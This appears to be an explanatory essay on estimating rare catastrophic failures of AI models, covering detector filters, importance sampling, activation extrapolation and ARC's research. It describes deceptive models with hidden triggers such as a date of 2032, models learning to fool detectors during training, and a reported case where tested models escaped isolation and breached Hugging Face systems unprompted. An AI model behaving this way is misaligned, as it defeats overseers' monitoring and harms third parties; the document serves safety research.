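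Choosing the right test examples is harder than collecting enough of them. Littlewood and Rushby call random testing statistically valid only if each test case is exactly as likely as it would be in real operation and testers can correctly tell whether the system handled it. For a catastrophe detector, the test cases would therefore have to match the catastrophes that the model being released would produce. A detector might miss one in a thousand of the catastrophes that people invented for a test, but nearly all of those that a new model produced. Its certificate would then be worthless for the new model, even though the detector was unchanged. A low estimate of p wouldn't help, because it leaves out whatever the detector misses. Developers would have to search for the new model's own failures to get the right examples, which is much of the work that the objector hoped to avoid.

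The objector can also avoid the backward calculation by proposing that the company permanently withdraw the assistant after the first real catch. As long as m holds for this model and staff recognise that catch at once, the risk stays below the 1% target whatever q is. At a q of 10⁻⁸, the company would withdraw the assistant after about five weeks on average. It would certainly want to know this before building a business on the assistant, but estimating q would then help protect its investment more than the public.

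### Models without their filter

A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts both publishing the weights and giving access through an interface the company controls as forms of deployment. A company can run its detector on everything that passes through its own interface, but anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without a detector.

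Without a filter, m is 1. If people used the published assistant for a billion outputs a year, q would have to be below 10⁻¹¹ to meet the same target, and naive sampling would need 300 billion clean runs to show this. Premise 4 fails here because the filter prevents nothing, and only evidence about the model itself can support the decision to publish. An estimate of q doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can retrain published weights, and a low q for the original model gives no assurance about a copy altered to remove its caution.

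A company may also run its own model without the filter. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of the risk. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

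So OpenAI had relied on a judgement about the model to decide whether to monitor it, and the judgement was wrong. A better forecast might have helped, but OpenAI responded by monitoring much more. It now monitors all internal use in which its frontier models work with tools, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This favours the objector, because a company that monitors everything doesn't have to predict which models need it, although such monitoring can't cover a stolen copy.

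### Forecasting failures from near misses

If a company can't run 300 million tests, it can try to learn more from each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, published in February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. A model might have a 1% chance of explaining how to make chlorine gas each time testers ask, yet refuse every time they try, so an ordinary test would record only refusals.

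The riskiest queries in a large deployment will usually be riskier than any in a small test. To forecast how much riskier, the researchers convert each elicitation probability u into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln u),

which increases with u. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score higher than ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, suggests that for many distributions ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, at the top of the range. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n queries should be near the level that one query in n exceeds, so they set S(ψ) = 1/n and solve for the score:

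ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Since a is negative, the forecast score rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a score of −1.5 (an elicitation probability of 1.1%) and the score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase. The worst query's forecast probability is then 6.6% among 10,000 queries, 19% among 100,000 and 37% among a million.

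Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

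The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment, which is closer to what the company in the example wants to know. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. With 1,000 test queries and deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. A company with a 1% limit would therefore want a forecast well below 0.05%. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model different instructions about its role and forecast the highest probability that it would choose power-seeking or other misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by only 0.05 on average.

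These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and both drew their queries from the same distribution. A thousandfold increase would take the company from a million test queries to its billion deployment queries, but the researchers checked their forecasts only at much smaller sizes, where measuring the true answer was feasible. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, they calculated the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. To cover the many forms a harmful answer can take, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each query. If an assistant produced a catastrophe once in 100 million outputs, 100 answers would almost never include one, leaving no near misses to extrapolate from. The method suits harms that some test queries come fairly close to causing.

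Jones and colleagues also suggest using the forecasts during deployment. Developers could track the highest elicitation probability so far and forecast how much longer they could run the model at low risk. The forecast could be useful even with a filter running, because a count of blocked outputs shows only what has already gone wrong.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Forecasts of this kind can miss a danger that doesn't resemble anything in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model where one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make the model comply with a harmful request. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion requests in deployment would include about a hundred. The scores of ordinary prompts may contain no information about the rare ones, in which case no method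 can forecast these failures from the test scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and used extrapolation to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They still prefer extrapolation to importance sampling, because causing many failures may be dangerous even in a test.

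Their solution, published in May 2026, is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split many tasks into a small set that stands for the test and a large set that stands for deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming consistently dangerous. When the researchers trained with one fixed split and no safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

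The researchers tested the new method on a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks they had optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained some. The method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model hadn't seen in training, which corresponds to a forecast about eight times closer to the truth. Training the model to fail less often reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In a second task, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training for better performance.

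The 60-fold figure comes from training that also lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the better forecasts were for a model that had practically stopped failing. The researchers tested another version of the training that changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. These reductions are a fairer measure of how much more a company could learn about a model without also making it much safer.

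The largest model trained had only 8 billion parameters, and most of the failures were a single token. Training also requires scores from a set of tasks as large as the deployment it represents, so a company can't use the method to avoid large-scale testing altogether. The method is worthwhile when developers need many later forecasts from small tests. The training set must also include the rare kinds of task. If a deceptive model behaves badly when its input convincingly shows that the year is 2032, and no training input does so, the forecast will remain wrong.

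### What companies require before release

A company would present numbers of this kind in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Littlewood and Rushby explain that in established industries, such a case begins with a list of the losses to avoid and a tolerable rate or likelihood for each. One aircraft standard requires a failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. The developers must then show with evidence that their system meets the standard.

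AI companies haven't reached that point. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

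In November, OpenAI described how it manages a model from training to public release. A model moves from isolated research to staff use and then to the public, and according to 日本時事新聞 it must pass a safety review before each move. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, so certifying the detector alone is not enough. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before public release, it runs more tests, including automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

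OpenAI also reviews the warnings its monitors raised while staff were using the model. A filter that has already run inside the company can therefore supply evidence for the release decision. The evidence is limited, since employees make far fewer requests than the public and are less likely to attack the model.

The standard of evidence for release is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting since August 2026, rules out deploying a model with certain dangerous capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Yang and colleagues argue that developers can decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable only if they have quantitative estimates. That is true of a target such as 1% a year, because checking whether a model meets it requires an estimate of the failure rate. An estimate of q could also support a company's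 decision that risks are "sufficiently minimized", but that wording doesn't require one.

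## How well rare failures can be estimated today

Developers might be able to estimate the flag rate p with importance sampling or activation extrapolation. Researchers have tested both methods on events as rare as one in a billion, but these events were much simpler than a catastrophe.

### Finding failures and reweighting them

Importance sampling replaces the input distribution D with another distribution, B, that produces failures more often. Let D(x) and B(x) be the probabilities of drawing input x from each. Researchers draw inputs from B, run the model and the detector, and give each flagged input the weight D(x)/B(x). Unflagged inputs count as zero. The average of these values estimates p, because

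E_D[ C(M(x)) ] = E_B[ (D(x) / B(x)) · C(M(x)) ],

where E_D and E_B are averages over inputs drawn from D and from B. This holds as long as B can produce every failure that D can.

Suppose only one input triggers the failure, and its probability is 10⁻⁹ under D and 10⁻³ under B. Each time it appears in a sample from B, it gets a weight of 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. In 10,000 draws from B it appears about ten times, so the estimate is about 10 × 10⁻⁶ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁹. With naive sampling from D, it would appear about once in a billion draws.

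The estimate can be too low if B rarely draws some of the inputs that cause failures. If B almost never draws the inputs that account for half of p, most estimates will be about half the true value, and the results will not show the error. If no input drawn from B causes a failure, the estimate is zero.

Wu and Hilton constructed B in two ways. The first treats each position in the input separately and makes a token more likely there if it tends to raise the model's score for the target token. The second, adapted from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. The walk can find combinations of tokens that the first method would miss, for example when a model produces the target only if the last two tokens of the input match.

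### Extrapolating from the model's internal values

Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find a failure. The more successful of Wu and Hilton's two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the vector of internal values that a model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. In their models, each vector has 512 entries. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vector for each.
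2. Rescale the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated, and choose a direction that strongly favours the target token.
3. Split each vector into a part **a** along that direction and a remainder **b**.
4. Combine every **a** with every **b** to get n² synthetic vectors, and calculate the fraction that would make the model output the target.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors. The computer can sort the **a** parts first, so it doesn't have to go through every pair.

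How much the recombination helps depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a simple case in which each part is a single random number. For an event with probability p = 10⁻⁸, their formulas imply that the method needs about 100 million runs if only **a** matters, which is no better than naive sampling. It needs about 1/√p, or 10,000, runs if the two parts matter equally, and about 28,000 if **b** counts twice as much as **a**.

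The method also assumes that **a** and **b** are independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. For example, if the model never produces large values of both at once, some synthetic vectors will be combinations that no input could cause, and the estimate may be too high. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs, its accuracy stopped improving before it matched that of importance sampling. They attribute this limit to the independence assumption.

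### The first benchmark and a retest

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish words. Each token was an independent random draw, so the inputs had the vocabulary of real text but made no sense. The target tokens had true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method had about 65,536 runs to estimate them.

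Naive sampling would almost always have returned zero on that budget, so Wu and Hilton used the best single guess for all the targets in its place. The table shows the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong, calculated from their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess (naive sampling) | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
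| Importance sampling, positions treated separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, and both families beat naive sampling. Only the random walk didn't become less accurate as the models got deeper. On the four-layer model, even the best method was wrong by a factor of about five, compared with 14 for a guess that used no information about the individual target. An error of that size would be acceptable for telling apart two models whose flag rates differ a thousandfold, but less so for a company whose model was close to its risk limit.

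These figures make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. They did this partly because their measure of error could not handle estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu object that developers wouldn't know any true probabilities in practice. In July 2026, they published a retest using a measure of error that can handle zeros. Both kinds of importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced those tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

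One method breaks a very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones. It starts with a set of internal vectors and, for each one, measures how far the target token's score is below the highest score. It discards the vectors with the largest gaps, copies the others, moves the copies slightly at random, and repeats this until the target token scores highest. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each round keeps half, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 rounds, since 2⁻³⁰ is about 10⁻⁹. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's real vectors, so a poor fit makes the estimate wrong. The method may also reach vectors that no actual input would produce.

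Parulekar and Liu found that their estimates were less biased than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates are the safer mistake in a release decision, but like false alarms, they can hide the difference between a deceptive model and a benign one.

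Wu and Hilton's reference values for the smallest probabilities are also uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, their 4.3 billion reference runs produce only about four hits, so the standard error is roughly 48% of the estimate.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

In these experiments the model always chose its highest-scoring token, so only the input was random. Deployed models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one. Let u(x) be the elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues' term for the chance that the detector flags the model's answer to prompt x. The flag rate p is the average of u(x) over the prompts in D.

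A flag rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a flagged answer. It could also mean that one prompt in a million always gets a flagged answer and the rest never do. Sampling more answers to a single prompt can reveal the first kind of risk but will almost certainly miss the second. An example of the second kind is a deceptive model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032.

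Three papers from 2026 estimate u(x) for a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues began by showing how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always output its most likely next token, but 74% of them received at least one harmful answer when it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

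To estimate such probabilities from fewer answers, they made an unsafe version of each model. They subtracted the model's average internal values on safe examples from those on unsafe ones, then added a multiple of the difference to its internal values as it wrote. They applied the same correction as before, but to outputs instead of inputs, weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities of about 10⁻⁴.

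An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19. Their 10,000 brute-force samples were too few to check the lower figure. They then used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so many requests in the 70% were variations on ones in the 30%.

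### Retraining a copy to fail

The largest reported gains come from Yang and colleagues (September 2026). They retrain a copy of the model until the rare event becomes common, then reweight the copy's outputs. The training objective makes the event more likely while keeping the copy close to the original, so that the reweighting factors don't vary too much. The event almost never happens at the start, so training needs a quantity that increases as the model gets closer to failing.

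In most of their 319 events, one particular token appeared within the next 10 to 50 tokens. In one group of tests, GPT-2 Small wrote 50 tokens and the events had probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. To get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, their method needed about 1,100 samples and naive sampling needed about 92 million. Training each copy took a further 38,400 runs. With all computing time included, the method was still 949 times as efficient as naive sampling. Over 80 single-token cases with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median gain was 5,670-fold. Some of these cases used Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters.

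The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. The method was at most 35 times as efficient as naive sampling when three chosen tokens had to appear in a particular order, and at most 11 times as efficient when they could appear in any order. These events were also more common, with probabilities above 10⁻⁶, which accounts for some of the difference.

A single token is convenient because the model calculates its probability at every step. Yang and colleagues could add up these probabilities, correcting for repeated appearances, to get an accurate reference value even if the token never appeared. They also used the probabilities as the hint for training the copy. Developers can't calculate the probability of a catastrophe this way, and they may not know what hint to use. For an agent that might delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the copy for issuing a delete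 command. If the agent could also destroy the data in another way, the copy might rarely do so, and most estimates would omit that kind of failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe copy of the model. The original model writes many answers in parallel, each with a weight. At regular intervals, the method sorts the partial answers into groups, duplicates answers in groups that have few and removes answers from crowded ones. If it turns one partial answer with a weight of 1/1,000 into ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is the total weight of the flagged answers at the end, and it is correct on average however the researchers choose the groups.

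The choice of groups determines whether the method is more efficient than naive sampling. On a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the researchers estimated the chance of a toxic story, which was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Their best version, which formed groups using the model's internal values early in the story and the toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as naive sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout made the method less than half as efficient as naive sampling, probably because the opening words don't show how a story will end. For Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreak results in the main comparison involve probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which naive sampling can already measure.

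Samples collected with the method can still give accurate estimates if developers later revise the detector. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic after collecting their samples. The versions of their method that used internal values remained within about 2% of the new reference probability. When they reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method, the estimate was 58% too low.

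### From short answers to working agents

The table lists the events for which researchers could check their estimates.

| Source | What varies | Models | Lowest probability checked | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | 1 to 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ | One particular next token |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | The same models | 10⁻⁹ | The same |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | About 10⁻⁴ | An answer that an automated judge calls harmful |
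| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | 10⁻⁹ | Mostly one token in a short text |
| Liu and colleagues | Outputs | A 33-million-parameter model and larger ones | About 10⁻⁵ | A toxic story or harmful answer |

None of these papers estimates how likely an agent is to carry out a harmful plan over many steps, and none uses a detector that runs its own investigation. The very low probabilities are for events that a program can recognise by comparing tokens. Researchers who used a more realistic judge checked much higher probabilities.

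Longer outputs make the weights harder to control because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If an unsafe copy makes every token of a dangerous output 1% more likely than the original model does, the weight is about 0.6 after 50 tokens. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 in an hour, and the weight would be about 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁶. Another dangerous output with slightly different ratios could have a weight hundreds of orders of magnitude larger or smaller, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on which outputs the researchers happened to draw.

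Angell and colleagues can reduce this problem by having the unsafe model write only the first part of an answer and letting the original model finish it. This suits harmful requests, where the opening words often determine whether a model refuses, but the outcome of a long engineering job may not be decided so early. They also explain how to extend the method to conversations by simulating the user's replies, but they tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

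A fallible detector also causes a problem for methods that search for flagged outputs, because they tend to find the kind that is easiest to produce. In the running example, false alarms outnumber detected catastrophes by about a thousand to one, so importance sampling could estimate p almost perfectly without ever producing a catastrophe.

### ARC's attempt to do without samples

ARC hopes to estimate how likely failures are from the network's structure, without having to search for them. Its *Competing with sampling* sets an intermediate goal called the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, given the right information about how a network works, a calculation from its structure can estimate its average output at least as accurately as naive sampling with the same computing power.

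A useful method for estimating rare failures would have to do much better than naive sampling. With n runs, the standard error of naive sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 10⁻⁸ and 65,536 runs, this is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, or 39 times the probability itself, so a method that always answered zero would have a smaller error.

In 2026, ARC researchers achieved something like this for MLPs, basic neural networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. Parulekar and Liu describe the result, which comes from *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling* by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Michael Winer and colleagues. The method assumes the inputs follow a bell curve and tracks statistical summaries of the values from one layer to the next. It can be more efficient than sampling, including for estimating the probability that the output crosses a rarely reached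 threshold. But the networks were untrained, with random weights. A hidden aim would come from training, which may also create relationships between internal values that these summaries don't capture.

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who wrote *Low Probability Estimation*, doubts that the approach is feasible for real models. One general obstacle is that a neural network can contain a hard search problem. For example, a network could fail only on inputs that solve a very difficult puzzle. Checking whether its failure probability is zero would then require finding out whether the puzzle has a solution, so no fast method is likely to be accurate for every possible network.

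ARC answers that an estimate needs to match only what the model itself "knows". If the model can't solve the puzzle either, it can't plan around the solution, and the estimator may treat a solution as unlikely to appear. But if a deceptive model has good reason to expect a chance to act, the estimator must take that expectation into account. For example, the RSA-2048 model might expect somebody to publish the prime factors, and an estimate that assumed they could appear only by a lucky guess would miss the danger. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for this part of ARC's plan.

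### No direct comparison with a filter

None of the five papers on language models compares estimating failures with filtering them, with the same detector and computing power for both. Their experiments also couldn't show which approach prevents more harm, because a filter with the same detector would block every failure the researchers count.

A fair comparison would need failures that the detector sometimes misses. Researchers could train a rare harmful behaviour into a model and give two teams the same imperfect detector. One team would use it to filter outputs, and the other would use it to estimate p and decide whether to retrain or withdraw the model. The researchers would then count the harm under each approach with a more reliable judge.

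In the 50-token tests, Yang and colleagues checked about 39,500 outputs, including those from training, to get one estimate for one prompt and one event. With the same number of checks, a filter could cover about 21 minutes of the engineering assistant's work.

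## Using the estimate to train the model

A runtime filter blocks bad outputs but doesn't make the model less likely to produce them. This can do harm if the detector sometimes misses, contrary to premise 4 of the objection. Training the engineering assistant to produce a tenth as many catastrophic outputs would also cut the number the detector misses to a tenth, provided the miss rate m stayed the same.

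The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes adjusting the model to lower its estimated flag rate. Developers can also train the model without an estimate, by penalising sampled outputs that the detector flags or by retraining on outputs that the runtime filter catches. Training on the estimate therefore adds something only when sampling and filtering produce no flagged outputs to train on.

### Penalising what sampling finds

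Developers can use reinforcement learning to penalize outputs that the detector flags, which makes those outputs less likely. As they become rarer, fewer appear in the samples, so training has fewer examples to correct.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* with DistilGPT2, a small language model. They limited its continuations of "This man is a" to two tokens so they could calculate the exact probability that it would use a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress.

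Their own method trains a second model to produce low-scoring outputs that the first model might still produce, then makes the first model less likely to produce them. The second model serves much the same purpose as the unsafe models that Angell and colleagues built for estimation. With this method, the probability of a bad output kept falling and ended far lower, without lowering the average score. On two larger models, with 135 million and about a billion parameters, the method also gave a better trade-off between average performance and very bad outputs, with half as many updates to the first model.

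A better search can therefore keep training going after ordinary sampling has stalled, without anyone estimating a probability. But the search still has to find failures, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the second model may have little to learn from if the original model rarely produces bad outputs. They also note that someone who stole a capable version of the second model could do serious harm with it.

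### Retraining on what the filter catches

A filter examines far more outputs than any test. In the running example, it catches about ten real catastrophes a year, whereas 65,536 test runs would produce an average of 0.0007. Developers can add each caught output, and the real request that led to it, to the training data. This strengthens the objection, because a filter can then improve the model as well as block its outputs.

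Staff would first have to remove the false alarms. If they trained on every flag, the assistant would mainly learn to avoid harmless actions that confuse the detector.

Retraining also comes too late if a model's failures all happen at once. Suppose every copy of a deceptive model starts acting against its users on the same day, and together the copies make a thousand attempts before anyone can retrain the model. A detector that misses one attempt in a thousand would have a 63% chance of missing at least one of them.

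### Three features that must coincide

Suppose the assistant causes a catastrophe only when three of its internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in a thousand, independently of the others. In 65,536 runs, each feature would be active about 65 times, but the chance that all three are active together in any run is about one in 15,000. Developers who train the model by penalising samples the detector flags would therefore almost certainly have no such samples to use.

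If they could tell from the model's weights that the three features together trigger the failure, they could multiply the rates:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

With about 65 appearances each, the three rates have standard errors of roughly 12%, which gives their product an error of about 21%. Training could reduce p by lowering these rates. Halving one would halve p, and halving all three would cut it eightfold. Training could also weaken the connection between the features and the catastrophic action, which would bring p down to zero without removing features the assistant may need for other work.

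| Training method | What developers have to train on | When they have it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise flagged samples | A 1 in 15,000 chance of a flagged output in 65,536 runs | Before deployment |
| Retrain on the filter's catches | About one catch in a billion outputs | After the model has attempted a catastrophe |
| Lower the estimate | An estimate of 10⁻⁹, accurate to about 20% | Before deployment |

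The estimate is the only one of these signals available in advance if the failure is too rare to sample and too hard to find by deliberate search. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a more extreme example, in which the detector flags an output only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples would be enough to estimate the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸, whereas naive sampling would need about 10¹⁸. ARC would use such estimates in two opposing training processes. One would adjust the input distribution D to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and the other would adjust the model to lower it.

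Jacob Hilton's model that waits for 2032 could work like the three-feature example. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton imagined that one neuron checks the president's name in a newspaper article and two others check further details. Testers who randomise the details might occasionally activate each neuron without ever activating all three together. An estimation method that examined the model's internals could still discover what the model would do if all three fired, and training could then select against that behaviour. Hilton hopes that once developers find such a branch in the model, they can simply remove it.

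The hard part is recognising a trigger that no test run has activated. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation uses only the values just before the model's output, so it would not trace how three neurons deep inside the model combine. Hilton said in a talk that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

### When lowering the estimate is adversarial training

Importance sampling can't provide this advantage. Training can lower its estimate only by changing what the model does on failing inputs like those the search found, and Wu and Hilton point out that this is essentially adversarial training. If the search finds no failures, the estimate is already zero and training can't reduce it.

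Hilton explained that importance sampling should cover the whole range of possible failures, while an adversary only needs to find some of them. Broader coverage could make adversarial training more thorough, but developers would still be training on failures they had found.

The new benefit therefore depends on activation extrapolation, the less accurate family in Wu and Hilton's tests. The Alignment Research Center argues that this family could offer new ways to reduce rare failures because it doesn't correspond to any method of searching for bad inputs. Errors that would be unacceptable in a release decision may also be acceptable in training, as long as lowering the estimate lowers the real risk too. Parulekar and Liu link the method's overestimates to a few extreme values in the model's activations. Training on an overestimate might waste effort on combinations of activations that never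 occur and make the model less useful.

ARC compares activation extrapolation with latent adversarial training, which also needs no failing input. There, researchers search for changes to a model's internal values that would make it misbehave, then train it to behave well despite them. This requires no probability estimate, so it gives the objector another alternative to estimation. But the search may find internal states that no input could cause, and a good estimate would help developers focus on the likely ones.

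ARC researchers have shown that training on an estimate is possible in a very simple setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how a basic network's average output would change as its weights changed. They used such calculations instead of samples to train one network to imitate another that had random weights and a different width. The task did not involve removing a rare failure. They also found that the advantage of their estimates over sampling grew as events became rarer.

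Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models for testing methods of this kind, includes one with 432 parameters. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match the accuracy of random sampling on that model by reasoning from its structure.

### Training against a fragile detector

Developers who train a model against the estimate are still training it against the detector, even if the estimator is perfect. The commenter who raised trusted monitoring pointed out, and ARC's side accepted, that a model that can learn to fool the detector when trained against it directly can also learn to do so when trained against an estimate based on it.

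If false alarms are negligible, the flag rate is p = q(1 − m), so training can lower p by making catastrophes rarer or by making them harder to detect. Suppose a filter lets through 0.01 catastrophes a year before training, and training the assistant then reduces detected catastrophes a hundredfold. If the catastrophe rate q has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰ and the miss rate m hasn't changed, the filter would let through only 0.0001 a year. If q hasn't changed and m has risen to 0.99, it would let through 9.9 a year, because it would miss almost every catastrophe, even though the lower flag rate would make the model appear safer.

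This danger applies to all three training methods, and it gives the objector a reason to use the detector only as a filter. Developers with two sufficiently different detectors could train against one and filter with the other.

Training can exploit errors in the estimator as well as errors in the detector. Suppose training made each of the assistant's three features a thousand times rarer, but made them always fire together. An estimate that multiplied their rates would fall from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸, while the true rate of catastrophe rose from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. A test of 65,536 runs would have only about a 6% chance of revealing the change. ARC's side acknowledged that it is hard to know whether such estimates are reasonable, especially when developers train against them.

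ARC's remaining advantage, which the commenter granted, is that it could suppress failures before deployment instead of after a monitor has caught one.

### A number to push down

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, is more hopeful about using ARC's estimates to train models than about using them as forecasts. Developers could train a model to lower the estimate without believing that it is the true probability of a catastrophe. Matolcsi thinks experiments that try this with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be fairly useful.

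To show how a forecast could go wrong, Matolcsi imagines a model that fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts, multiplying the rates gives a predicted failure rate of 8 × 10⁻¹². But untrue prompts may often be unkind too. That correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so developers can't reliably discover it by studying the model.

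Hilton's example shows why a bad forecast can still be a good training signal. In 2032, real articles will contain the right president and the right details, so all three neurons will fire together repeatedly. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ from randomised articles would be useless for predicting the model's behaviour that year. But if developers had reduced that estimate to zero by removing the trigger, the model would be safe from that trigger in 2032.

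Somebody still has to design an input distribution that contains the trigger. Matolcsi expects this to be very hard, because the inputs must look realistic and the designers must guess, without any examples, what kind of situation is dangerous. Developers would also eventually need probabilities they could trust to put an upper bound on the remaining risk.

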